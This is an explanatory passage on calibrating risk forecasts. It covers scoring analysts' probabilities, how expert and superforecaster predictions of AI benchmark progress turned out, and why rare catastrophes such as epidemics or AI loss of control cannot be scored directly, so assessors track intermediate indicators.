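In the top row, twice as many events happened as expected, but the keepers should wait for more data, because four or more events in 20 would occur about 13% of the time even if the true chance were 10%. The bottom row shows a real problem. If the true chance were 90%, 37 or fewer events in 50 would occur only about one time in a thousand. These assessors are overconfident when they feel nearly sure, and they should lower such estimates in the next version.

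The public dataset for *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* is a good template for the record. It lists each forecast's probability, time window, outcome and Brier score, as well as its difficulty and importance ratings and the analyst's experience. Mandel and Barnes used the extra columns to find that senior analysts were better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't, and that forecasts were more cautious on more important questions.

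### How forecasts about AI have turned out

In 2022 a tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. By September 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, and Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored them. The table shows the probability that each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
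|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a general-knowledge test | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all resolved questions. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The whole panel's median was much more accurate than a typical member's forecast, which is a reason to record a panel's median alongside any split.

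Forecasters have also underestimated progress more recently. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% success on METR's measure. A model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

In the laboratory trial, however, forecasters made the opposite mistake and expected AI to help novices far more than it did. These results suggest that people underestimate how fast benchmark scores will rise and may overestimate how much a high score helps somebody in practice. One trial is weak evidence for the second point, but it is still a good reason not to raise every estimate in a register just because forecasters underestimated benchmark scores.

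### Catastrophes that can't be scored

A calibration table needs many resolved forecasts, and a register of rare catastrophes will have almost none. Suppose one assessor puts the annual chance of a terrible epidemic at 0.2% and another puts it at 1%. The first estimate implies a 98% chance of ten years without one, and the second implies a 90% chance, so ten years without an epidemic would only slightly favour the lower estimate. It would take almost 290 years without one to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

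Loss of control has the same problem over a shorter period. If the specialists' 13% and the tournaments' 0.35% referred to the same event, a reader who initially found both equally credible would favour the lower figure by only 53 to 47 if that event had not happened by September 2030. A catastrophe would favour the higher figure by about 37 to one, but it would come too late to be useful.

Assessors therefore turn to intermediate indicators, such as test results, near misses and the success rates of novices in trials. The results are known within months, so assessors can score forecasts of them. The indicators can show whether a step towards harm is getting easier, and whether assessors were wrong about how the harm would happen. If assessors think AI gives novices a great deal of practical help and a trial finds none, they have reason to revise their view, even though an epidemic was unlikely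 that year.

Estimating the probability of the catastrophe from indicators takes a further judgement about how closely the two are linked, and the link can be weak. When the forecasters imagined that AI gave its users a fivefold advantage, they raised their estimate of the outbreak risk only about twofold, because an attack needs much more than laboratory skill. Bengio and colleagues note that, for loss of control, it is hard even to assess what level of capability would be dangerous enough to require action.

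In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on the risks by 2100. We therefore can't yet use short-term accuracy to decide whether to trust the worried specialists or the sceptical forecasters on long-term risk.

Before the results of a trial or test come in, each assessor can at least write down what the likelihood will become under each possible result. If the estimate then doesn't change as written, the assessor has to explain why in the log. An indicator also stops being informative once models pass it, as they did with the virology test several years before most forecasters expected. The entry should then name the next indicator.
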